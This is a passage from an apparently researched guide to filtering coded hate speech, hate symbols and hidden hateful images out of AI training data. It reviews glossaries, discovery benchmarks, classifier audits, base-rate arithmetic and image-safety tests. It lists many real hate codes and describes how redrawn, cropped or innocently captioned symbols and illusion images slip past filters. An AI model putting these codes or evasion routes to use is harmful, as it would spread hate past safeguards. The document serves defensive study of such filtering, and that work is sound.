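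Some of the glossary was probably outdated. Its ideology labels included both "Left-wing" and "Left Wing", and both "White Supremacist" and "White Supremacy", which suggests that nobody had tidied it for some time. But ADL could have revised the old entries or removed the worst ones, so their age doesn't explain why it deleted the whole glossary within a day of Musk's post. The pressure very likely determined the timing, and probably the decision too.

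The entries that caused the trouble were about organisations and movements, not codes. Leaving people and groups out of a new list avoids some of that risk. Anyone who relies on someone else's list should save a dated copy, where the licence permits it, because public resources in this field often disappear. Perspective API, for example, will shut down at the end of 2026, according to Decoding Antisemitism's *Decoding Hate*.

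### What an entry should record

A list of words is enough for a blocklist but not for most coded content. A useful entry starts with the variants. For 271k, ADL lists 271 and 271,000 as alternative names and describes a meme that uses 271,301. The entry also needs the hateful meaning and the innocent ones, ideally with an example of each. The number 311 stands for the Ku Klux Klan, because K is the eleventh letter and 3 times 11 gives three Ks, but it is also the name of a Nebraska rock band with no connection to hate.

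Each listed code usually needs more than one date. The document behind 271k dates from 1979, and a Canadian Holocaust denier used it in court in the 1980s, but ADL found that the number became a popular shorthand only around 2024. A filter that treated the code as forty years old would flag many prices and population figures in older text for no benefit.

Political phrases can become codes just as gradually. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched a century of speeches in the US Congress for racial dog whistles and used voting records to track how conservative the speakers were. Use of "property rights" shifted towards more conservative speakers from the 1960s, and use of "welfare reform" did so from the 1990s. The searches also counted literal uses, so these dates are approximate.

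Some codes on the list also need an end date. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder, and very conservative speakers in Congress used the name. Critics then condemned the advertisement as racist. Soon the speakers who mentioned Horton were much more liberal, probably because many were criticising the advertisement, and the name stopped working as a dog whistle. A filter that still treated it as one would mostly delete criticism of racism.

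An entry should also record who judged the expression hateful and on what evidence, because some judgements are political. Mendelsohn and colleagues label their sample entry, "sex-based rights", transphobic, citing a blog post. Many people who use the phrase would say they mean it literally and would reject the label. A developer who imports the glossary without reading it takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing.

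The glossary classes each expression as either a dog whistle or not, which its compilers acknowledge is a simplification. For filtering, it is more useful to estimate how often the expression is hateful, with separate figures for forums and ordinary websites where possible, because the estimate helps the developer choose an action. A filter might delete any forum page with an invented hateful word, send pages with 271k to a language model, and count 88 only when there are other clues. Each entry should also give the date it was created, which is needed to calculate the listing lag, and the date it was last reviewed.

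### Whether a public list helps evaders

Publishing a code also shows its users that outsiders have noticed it. Mendelsohn and colleagues write that dog whistles fall out of use as outsiders become aware of them, so a public entry may speed up the move to a new code. This is a problem for platform moderators, but it matters less for a training-data filter, because an entry still matches archived posts after people stop using the code. The users of a code already know what it means, so a glossary mostly informs everyone else.

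A developer's own working list is more sensitive. If published, it would show which spellings the filter matches and which codes are missing, so a person who wanted to plant text in the training data could check the text against the list first. But outsiders can find mistakes only in lists they can see. Stranisci and colleagues could test the word list used to filter the C4 dataset because it is public, and they recommend that developers release their lists along with figures on how often each one flags different identity groups. A reasonable compromise is to publish the codes and those figures, and to show the exact matching rules and thresholds only to auditors.

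### What word lists do in practice

In their audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran four training-data filters, along with the three chatbot safety models, on English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms (the list C4 used). The others were the small text classifier from Dolma and HateBERT, a neural classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The researchers compared the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged with 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents.

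The safety models, whose results tend to match those of the sexual word list, agreed only weakly with the three filters aimed at hate or toxicity. This suggests that these tools may miss coded content, which usually contains neither slurs nor sexual terms.

The filters also missed hate, though it is hard to say how much. One safety model, MD-Judge, classified 2,948 of the sentences that no filter had flagged, about 1%, as toxic and demeaning content. Stranisci and colleagues present this as a failure of the filters, but people did not check all 2,948 sentences, and they disagreed with most of the safety models' verdicts that they did check. The true number of missed hateful sentences could be much lower, or it could be higher, since MD-Judge may also have missed coded hate.

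The best-known result is how often each system flags sentences that mention different groups. The table gives the percentages for cisgender people (those who are not transgender), transgender people and Central Americans.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
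| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

Of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested, only the sexual word list flagged transgender people and Central Americans more often than cisgender people. The slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged both groups less often. Stranisci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the filters and safety models over-flag marginalised groups. A developer who uses C4's list has more reason to worry about over-flagging these two groups than one who uses only a hate classifier. The figures for Central Americans may be extreme because many of the sentences came from adult sites, which often advertise people by nationality.

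According to the paper, the percentages are removal rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, not across the web as a whole. If so, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, because every sentence would be counted at least once, but for cisgender people they add up to only 77%. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

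The researchers then asked annotators whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that safety models flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, which they gave for 76 sentences. One of these, flagged by the Dolma classifier, described how to examine a wart. They kept another 54 for expressing political views and 16 as first-person testimony.

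The 88.5% figure doesn't establish that fewer than one in eight flagged sentences deserved removal. Only two people annotated the sentences, both linguistics undergraduates on an internship. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but much of that agreement could be chance, and their kappa was only 0.46. The researchers had also deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the sample probably has more borderline cases than a filter would normally flag. They call the annotation a first-pass audit, not a benchmark.

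One of the 54 political sentences shows why annotators need a written policy. Its author claims that Democrats are using asylum as a pretext to bring in foreigners as voters. All three safety models flagged the sentence, but none of the filters did, and the annotators wanted to keep it to preserve the political view. Someone who studies the far right might instead recognise a version of the "great replacement" conspiracy theory, in which elites replace the native population with immigrants. Both readings are defensible, so unless the developer chooses between them in advance, the decision will depend on which one the annotator prefers.

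### Whether the same methods serve censors

Training-data filters can also be used for other purposes. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for making models safe work equally well for whoever defines "harmful". Filtering training data is the most expensive of these methods because it requires training a model from scratch. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't reproduce facts that were absent from its training data unless someone supplies them later.

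Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 Financial Times article on Chinese AI companies that remove "problematic" information from training data and build lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. They add that even Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese. That last example is a different problem, because state censorship, rather than filtering by the Western developers, had made the missing views scarce in the available Chinese text.

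The censorship objection is much stronger against tools that discover codes automatically than against lists of known ones. Censors may not need research on hate speech, since Chinese companies already have keyword lists and a government can ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. A list of neo-Nazi numbers wouldn't help censors find dissidents. But methods for detecting coded language in general could, because people who live under censorship write in code too. A program that works out what "pigeons" means on a forum could also work out what "May 35" means. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn of this risk, and add that marginalised groups may use coded language for their own safety.

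Ball and Hackemann want safety work to continue because they think unprotected models would do serious harm. Another argument for filtering hate is that developers already discard most of the web for being too short, repetitive or unhelpful. A developer who refuses to filter hate is still choosing what the model is trained on, but without considering hate. Filtering training data also differs from government censorship, because people can still read the original page.

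These arguments justify a filter with a narrow purpose, but that purpose could still widen. Ball and Hackemann call for disclosure to independent auditors, tests for suppressed information that work without a developer's cooperation, and competition between many models. A written removal policy would make the auditors' job easier. If the policy covers only hateful use of listed codes, and an auditor finds criticism of a government among the deleted pages, the developer has violated the policy.

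## Finding new codes and telling them from ordinary speech

A developer has two separate tasks in handling the "pigeons" code. The first, discovery, is noticing that members of the fishing forum use the word for immigrants and adding it to the code list. The second, disambiguation, is deciding which of the many pages that mention pigeons are about birds. Mistakes matter much less in discovery, where a bad suggestion wastes only a minute or two of a reviewer's time. In disambiguation, even a small error rate can misclassify many pages, because it applies to every page that contains the word.

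### The FETCH! benchmark

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for discovering dog whistles. A program receives a collection of posts and a few known dog whistles, called seeds, and has to find others in the same posts. The benchmark takes its known dog whistles from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, using one fifth as seeds and leaving the rest for the program to find.

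The benchmark has three collections. The easiest has 16,000 Reddit posts that each contain a dog whistle. The next has about 300,000 posts from Gab, where coded hate is common. The third, meant to resemble an ordinary platform, has 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022. It is still easier than real life, because the researchers deliberately included a million tweets that matched the glossary. Many of those tweets must use the terms in their ordinary sense, since the glossary includes common words such as "Google" and "butterfly".

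FETCH! scores the expressions that a program suggests, not whole posts. It combines precision and recall in a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision so that human reviewers have fewer bad suggestions to read:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A program with 10% precision and 1.5% recall scores about 4.7%. With the two figures swapped, it would score only 1.8%.

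### From word vectors to EarShot

The older methods all assume that new codes appear near the same words as old ones. Word2Vec gives each word a row of numbers based on the words that occur near it, so words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. Sasse and colleagues took the ten words whose numbers were closest to each seed's, then the ten closest to each of those, and so on for up to ten rounds. They also tried joining common two- and three-word phrases into single terms before the search.

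The masked-word method hides the seed in up to 2,000 sentences and uses a language model to find the words most likely to fill the gap. For "The ___ control the banks", the results might include another code for Jews, but also an ordinary word such as "governments". This method can only propose single tokens, so it would miss a phrase such as "dual citizens", which antisemites use to question the loyalty of American Jews. A phrase method avoids this limit by extracting phrases from the posts, keeping the 1,000 most similar to the seeds, and using a language model to score how well each one fits in a seed's place.

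EarShot, the researchers' own system, compares whole posts. It works in three steps:

1. A small model turns each post into a row of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the results.
2. For each post that contains a seed, the system looks up the post with the most similar numbers. The two posts may not share a single word.
3. The system extracts possible codes from the posts it has found. In the "direct" version, a language model lists any dog whistles in each post. In the "filtered" version, a hate-speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program picks out the most distinctive words from the rest.

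The table shows the best F0.5 score for each method, in per cent.

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Masked word | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Phrase | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| EarShot, filtered | 14.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| EarShot, direct | 23.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Sasse and colleagues write that the earlier methods scored below 5% on all three collections, which is true except for Word2Vec's 5.9% on Reddit. EarShot beat the best earlier score by about 17 points on Reddit, 4 on Gab and 2 on Twitter. The Reddit result probably overstates EarShot's performance, because GPT-4 had chosen the dog whistles in those posts, which gives an advantage to methods that rely on a language model.

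The Twitter scores are less impressive than they look. The filtered version had a precision of 10% and a recall of 1.5%, which means it found about two of some 140 dog whistles in about twenty suggestions. The direct version found 60% of them, or roughly 85, but it made about 9,000 suggestions, so fewer than one in a hundred were right. Someone with 150 hours to read the list, at a minute per suggestion, might well prefer it to the two codes from the filtered version, even though that version scored higher.

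None of the methods found a dog whistle written as an emoji. They also missed phrases with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and had trouble with recent codes, such as "jogger", a racist code from 2020. Hate-speech classifiers tend to select posts with open slurs, so the filtered version returned mostly slurs on Gab, while plain Word2Vec found subtler expressions.

FETCH! uses known codes as a stand-in for new ones, which distorts the scores in both directions. The glossary may have been in the language models' training data, which would raise their scores. A code that is missing from the glossary counts as an error, which lowers them. EarShot, for example, got no credit for finding that Gab users wrote "Wakandans", after the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, as an insult for Black people. Sasse and colleagues also count "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" among the new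 dog whistles, but both are ordinary political words that don't belong on a blocklist.

EarShot used small open language models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, because they are easier for others to rerun. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about what a current model could do.

### The search for new antisemitic terms

In *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*, Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues at American University focused on antisemitism. They started with 659 posts from platforms popular with extremists, which analysts had found by searching for 16 known antisemitic expressions. A program selected two- and three-word phrases that were distinctive of particular posts and frequent in the whole collection. It then dropped any phrase containing an openly Jewish word, because such phrases are not coded, which left 94 candidates.

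The team then used BERT, an early language model, to compare the words around each candidate with the words around 14 of the known expressions. The program labelled a candidate antisemitic if this similarity was above the median in at least nine of ten comparisons, each using a different amount of surrounding text. The team itself judged 29 of the 94 candidates to be antisemitic. The best version of the program found about 24 of those 29 (83% recall) among the 38 or so terms it picked (63% precision). It found "FEMA camps", from a conspiracy theory about plans to imprison Americans, but also wrongly picked "big part" and "New York City".

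That check was fairly loose. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024), the team searched Google for each phrase that was not in a glossary, both alone and with the word "antisemitism". They counted a phrase as antisemitic if the first page of results linked it to antisemitism. The test shows that someone has made the connection, but not that most people who use the phrase intend it.

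*Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, by Melillo, Emami and colleagues in the same project, compared software with people. Three teams received 47,186 posts from January and February 2024, collected with 24 seed terms. One team was three human analysts, who read a sample of 100 posts per seed term. The second was a single researcher with software. In the third, a mixed team, software made suggestions and one analyst checked them. Experts then counted the terms that were antisemitic, new and still in regular use in March.

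| Team | Terms submitted | New antisemitic terms | Of these, coded | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 59 | 10 | 2 | 28 |
| Software | 129, cut from 815 | 15 | 11 | 45 |
| Mixed | 40 | 12 | 2 | 41 |

The mixed team had the best precision, at 30%. The software's official figure was 12%, but that was after three analysts had removed 686 of its 815 suggestions. Across all 815, its precision was under 2%. Yet the software found most of the coded terms, which were the hardest to find and the main purpose of the search.

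Only five of the 32 new terms appeared on more than one team's list, so the three teams together probably missed many others. A developer would do well to have analysts read some posts without the software's help as well as check its suggestions. The contest was small, though, and the experts who judged it came from the analysts' own group.

Software can also look at who uses a word. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) describes a method that tracks words and users over time, on the principle that a community's own vocabulary spreads among its members. Tested on anti-women forums, it had an average precision of 0.77 and produced a list of 455 new terms. This could help identify codes such as "pigeons", whose surrounding words look harmless. But web crawls often omit who wrote what, so a developer may have to run the method on forum data collected separately.

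### What stronger models can do

Members of the American University team still argued in a May 2026 Religion News Service article that machines alone cannot understand slang or context. Newer models have weakened that argument, but people still need to check the results.

*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tested models on tweets with drug terms altered to imitate newly invented slang. Recall for a word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration fell from 95% to 10% after the change. Four language models also caught fewer tweets than before, but still more than half, and at least 92% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. They could evidently work out some unfamiliar words from context. Drug slang may be easier to recognize than coded hate, however, because people who discuss drugs often mention doses, prices or effects.

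In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Much of the coded language in the posts was unrelated to hate, such as three emojis that together stand for "porn star". The best F1 score for deciding whether a post contained a code was 0.84, compared with 0.51 for Word2Vec. The models were worse at marking the coded words themselves, which someone compiling a list of codes would need. The best recall on that task was 0.66, even though a partial match could count as correct.

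GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 when the prompt didn't explain how codes work and 0.84 when it described 11 ways of making them, including respelling, sound-alikes and emojis. Some narrower explanations led to worse results than no explanation. With the full explanation, the model caught more of the coded words but also wrongly marked more innocent ones.

Example posts help even more when a model has to explain a code. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to define words from an incel forum. Experts judged 44.7% of the definitions correct when the prompt contained only the word, and 90.3% when it also included ten posts that used the word. When the model had to decide whether a word belonged to a group's private vocabulary, its best F1 score was 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. One likely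 reason for the gap is that incels build many words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx".

These results suggest that EarShot would do considerably better with a current model in its last step, especially if the model saw several posts for each candidate. None of these studies ran FETCH!, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A stronger model would not fix the earlier steps. If the nearest-neighbour search doesn't retrieve the post about pigeons, the language model cannot explain it.

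### Silent Signals and the problem of double meanings

Once a code is on the list, a model no longer has to infer what it might mean. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used this to build a collection of 16,550 coded uses of dog whistles. They searched for expressions from the glossary in comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums and in more than a century of US Congress speeches, and found about 7 million matches. They then had GPT-4 sort a random sample of just over 100,000.

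For each expression, the researchers gave GPT-4 the coded meaning and ten passages, and asked which passages used the code. They ran every question three times and kept a passage only if all three answers agreed that it was coded. About one in six passed, even though the passages came from places chosen for their controversial content.

In a trial on 124 hand-labelled passages, this method had a precision of 95.7%. The researchers later checked 400 examples from the finished collection and found that 85.3% were labelled correctly. If that rate holds throughout, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples have the wrong label. In some of the errors they found, the writer was using the term as a code, but with a different meaning from the one in the glossary. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, for instance, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Counting such cases as correct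 raises the figure to 89.4%.

Most of the remaining errors were passages that refer to a coded meaning without endorsing it. For example, in 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that many Muslims feared the US campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam, and GPT-4 labelled her use of "terrorist" as coded. A developer trying to remove only hateful uses would want to keep that speech, so anyone training a classifier on Silent Signals should look for such passages first. The check covered only passages that GPT-4 had accepted, so it gives no estimate of how many coded passages the three-run rule discarded.

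Kruk and colleagues also tested models and people without telling them which expression to look for. On 100 passages, half of them with a dog whistle, GPT-4 correctly judged whether one was present 85% of the time. The 62 crowd workers, who had no special training, were right 67% of the time. Human review is therefore an improvement only if the reviewers know the codes.

Both people and models can misread short posts. *ToxiFrench* (2025) cites a French comment that reads "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes". In some French forums, "Swedes" is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini explained the comment as a remark about prices, and a French reader who didn't know the code would probably have done the same.

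Models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a test on coded Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of the two. The best model for a filter depends largely on how rare the coded use is.

### Why most flagged pages can be innocent

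Melillo and colleagues ran into this problem with "Skype", one of their seed terms. Internet users began using it as a code for Jews in 2016 because it resembles a slur. The word brought in more than 21,000 posts, 45% of all the posts in the contest. The great majority were about the video-calling app, and all three teams gave up on the term.

Even when a classifier is good, most of the documents it flags can be innocent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a phrase appears in 1,000,000 documents and 1% of them, or 10,000, use it as a code. A classifier catches 90% of the coded documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 9,000 coded documents and 49,500 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are coded, is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

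The general formula, with *b* for the share of uses that are coded, is:

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

The same classifier gives very different results as that share changes.

| Share of uses that are coded | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Many test sets resemble the top row. Of the posts that Firoozfar and colleagues used, 45% contained a code, because the researchers had searched for likely examples. A classifier's precision will be much lower on the open web, where codes are rarer, than on such a test. To reach 90% precision in the example, the classifier would need to cut its false-alarm rate fiftyfold, to about 0.1%.

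Automatic removal would delete between five and six innocent documents for every coded one, though this is only 5% of the innocent uses. The model would lose very little if the mistakes were random, but they probably aren't. The innocent pages most likely to be flagged are those that resemble hateful ones, such as news reports about the code, replies that challenge it and posts by members of the targeted group. Before deleting anything, a developer should read a sample of the flagged pages to see what kinds of text would disappear.

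Reviewing every flagged document by hand is rarely practical. At a minute each, 58,500 documents would take 975 hours, or about six months of full-time work for a single phrase. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate precision to within about four percentage points. Estimating recall is much harder because the 1,000 coded documents that the classifier missed are spread among 941,500 unflagged ones, and a sample of 400 unflagged documents would probably include none of them.

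Checking the flagged documents with a second model can raise precision. If that model had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, 8,100 coded and 2,475 innocent documents would remain, a precision of 77%. In practice, two language models tend to misclassify the same passages, so the gain would be smaller. Running one model three times, as Kruk and colleagues did, removes random errors but not the ones it makes every time.

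Limiting the filter to certain sites can help as much, and it requires no extra computation. Suppose 100,000 of the documents come from forums where the code is common, and these contain 9,000 of the 10,000 coded uses. The original classifier, applied only to these forums, would flag 8,100 coded documents and 4,550 innocent ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 64%, while recall over the whole collection would fall from 90% to 81%. The 900,000 documents from other sites, including most of the news reports and ordinary conversations, would stay in the training data.

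## Filtering hateful symbols and hidden images

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. The caption is usually the picture's alt text, a short description that web pages include for people who cannot see the picture. Either half of a pair can be hateful while the other looks harmless, so a developer has to check both.

### How developers screen image-text pairs

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a current pipeline that cut 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million. Most of the pairs were removed for reasons unrelated to harm. The two largest sources held about 2.8 billion pairs, and the team kept about 91 million of them after dropping small pictures and ones a model scored as unattractive. Many memes are small and unattractive, so this step probably removes a lot of them, hateful or not.

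Many of the pairs had already passed a similarity filter. The non-profit LAION, which assembled the largest source, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP turns a picture and its caption into two rows of numbers, and the similarity score measures how closely the rows match. LAION dropped pairs that scored below 0.28, but the score measures only how well the caption fits the picture. The caption "swastika flag" fits a photograph of a swastika flag very well. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites hypothetical examples in which a racist or misogynist caption would pass and a reasonable description of the same picture would not.

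For safety, Aubin and colleagues ran three classifiers for explicit images and removed any picture that at least one of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of the pool, including some harmless ones. The team also inspected the 100 closest matches to a few explicit pictures and found nothing more to remove. They describe no filter for hateful symbols, but the same search, started from pictures in a hate symbol database, would be an easy first check.

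A fingerprint made with an exact hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. A perceptual hash records the coarse pattern of light and dark and survives resizing, but Aubin and colleagues found it unreliable for crops, mirror images and colour changes. Accepting looser matches doesn't solve the problem, because the hash then also matches unrelated pictures with a similar layout, such as a bee and a motocross rider on plain backgrounds.

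A copy detector trained to recognise edited versions of a picture handles those changes much better, but the writing in a picture has little effect on its scores. Two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations got a similarity score of 0.91, well above the team's cut-off of 0.75. Memes often reuse one picture with many texts, so a developer who used this tool to delete copies of a hateful meme would probably delete harmless ones too.

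Caption checks use the word lists and text classifiers described earlier, but they have less context because captions are short. The table shows how the filters would probably handle a known symbol after various changes, judging from how the filters work. A classifier for explicit images would let through every version in the table.

| Change | Similarity score | Fingerprint | Caption check |
|---|---|---|---|
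| Redrawn | Passes if the caption fits | No match, because it is a new picture | Catches only openly hateful captions |
| Cropped | Passes if the caption still fits | Copy detector often matches; other hashes usually don't | Same |
| Stylised | May fail if CLIP no longer recognises what the caption names | Copy detector may match a recoloured copy, but not a new design | Same |
| Made part of a meme | Hard to predict | Copy detector may also match harmless memes | Misses words inside the picture |
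| Given an innocent caption | Passes if the caption describes something visible | No effect | Passes |

Memes are difficult for all of these filters because the harm often comes from the combination of picture and text, as *Beyond Hate* (2026) points out. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that unrelated text or logos in a picture can also mislead models like CLIP, partly because web captions often repeat the words visible in the picture.

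### What audits of LAION found

LAION's datasets are public, so outsiders could check them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined the first large one, LAION-400M, and found its labels for explicit pictures unreliable. The paper called for filters that use text and images together.

For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate speech classifier on 16 million captions. It flagged 0.298% of those from LAION-400M as hateful, targeted or aggressive, and 0.344% of those from the larger LAION-2B-en. One possible reason for the increase is that LAION had lowered its similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger set.

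The audit also showed that filtering pictures does little to remove hateful captions. Among pictures that LAION's own classifier rated safe, 0.24% had a probably hateful caption, which would be nearly five million pairs in a set of two billion. Some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women. The exact rates are less certain because the hate classifier makes mistakes in both directions. It gave a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants a hatefulness score of 0.90, and it would presumably miss most coded captions.

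In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B using fingerprint-matching tools such as PhotoDNA (Stanford, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION (2024) then compared its links and files with more than 16 million known fingerprints, removed 2,236 links and released a revised set of 5.5 billion pairs. It had already computed exact hashes of its pictures in 2023 to stop anyone from inserting false ones.

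LAION concluded that classifiers alone are not reliable enough to filter abuse images and recommended using lists of known files from expert organisations. Such lists suit abuse images because the same files keep circulating. But anyone can redraw a hate symbol, so a list of files would cover only certain pictures of it.

### What newer image-safety models catch

Newer filters are designed to assess what a picture means. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, looks for inappropriate content in general, not just nudity. Other filters are vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, so a developer can use one to judge images.

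These models can still interpret images too literally. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the small open model Qwen2-7B correctly described everything in a meme about a "family trip in Mexico" but missed the cruel irony that made it hateful.

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested a common disguise in which cartoon animals stand in for people. Nazi propaganda drew Jews as rats, and a recent TikTok video that mocked Black women with a gorilla in a pink wig got 3.9 million views before its removal. The researchers collected 4,370 generated pictures that showed racist scenes with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or the toy character Labubu. They also tested 30 hateful pictures of people. The table gives recall in per cent.

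| Model | 30 pictures of people | 4,370 pictures of characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97 | 67.7 |
| Q16 | 80 | 57.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 42.5 |
| LlavaGuard | 70 | 28.0 |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because many of the animal pictures came from descriptions of other scenes. But GPT-5.5 caught only 76.6% of the animal pictures edited directly from the 30 originals, so the animals seem to make a difference. Commercial moderation services from OpenAI and Amazon caught none of the 30 originals, and Chu and colleagues left both services out of the main test.

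Chu and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first calls a model three times for each picture, to describe the scene, rewrite the description with people in place of animals, and judge the result. It had a recall of 92.7% and an F1 score of 0.962. The second, a small model fine-tuned on such pictures, did better, with a recall of 97.2% and an F1 score of 0.979.

The first method may still be the better choice for a training-data filter. It wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless pictures, while the fine-tuned model, judging by its scores, wrongly flagged about 48. If one picture in a thousand were hateful, about 53% of the pictures flagged by the first method would be hateful, compared with only about 7% of those flagged by the fine-tuned model. These figures are rough because three false alarms are too few to give a precise rate and most of the harmless pictures were generated images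 of everyday scenes.

### Hateful illusions

A picture can also hide a message in the arrangement of an ordinary scene. In a well-known harmless example, a crowd on a city street forms the word "OBEY" when the viewer steps back or shrinks the picture. People have used AI image generators to hide slurs and Nazi symbols in the same way.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, built a test set of such hateful illusions. They chose 62 messages: 23 slurs or hateful slang terms and 39 symbols, including the swastika. They placed each message in 30 different scenes, producing 1,860 images. Three annotators checked every image and judged that 1,571 contained a complete, recognisable message. The message was easy to see in 1,031 of these, but in the other 540 it became visible only with help, such as blurring or zooming out.

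The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. They also showed the systems the 62 messages without hiding them, to separate failure to see a message from failure to recognise it as hateful. The table gives the percentage that some of the better-known systems flagged.

| System | Open slurs | Open symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
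| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-4o recognised every open message but almost none of the hidden ones, so its problem was detecting them. Instructing the models to look for hidden patterns step by step hardly helped. LLaVA-Next did best with those instructions, and it scored only 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols. The models also did poorly on harmless messages. When Qu and colleagues hid single digits in scenes, no model named more than 10% of them.

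The likely cause is the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. All the open models in the test use a similar design for this part, and many use CLIP itself. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP gave similar numbers to pictures of the same scene, whatever message they contained. CLIP learned from web captions, which usually describe the most obvious things in a picture. Someone who captions the street scene will mention the crowd, so captions like this do little to teach CLIP the shape that the crowd forms.

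This also means a hateful illusion with an innocent caption should pass a similarity filter easily, since the caption fits the scene. The vision-language models in this test are several generations old. Current ones may do better, but a developer should test them before assuming so, because GPT-4o had already learned every symbol.

Blurring pictures and then increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But every picture in the main test was hateful, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test does not measure how many harmless pictures these systems would flag after blurring.

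### Adaptive view retrieval

In *Now You See the Hate*, published in July, Chen and Soydaner (2026) address that gap with a method called adaptive view retrieval. It examines seven views of each picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, one that traces edges, three that separate a foreground shape from its background, and one that is heavily smoothed. No single view works for every picture. Smoothing removes the distracting detail around a hidden word, for instance, but a clearly visible symbol may stand out better when separated from the background.

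The method works in four steps:

1. It makes the same seven views of the picture and of every message in a library of known slurs, symbols and harmless digits.
2. CLIP turns each view into a row of numbers.
3. A small trained network decides how much weight to give each view of this particular picture, and the program finds the library entry that matches best.
4. Another small network uses the weighted views to decide whether the picture is harmful.

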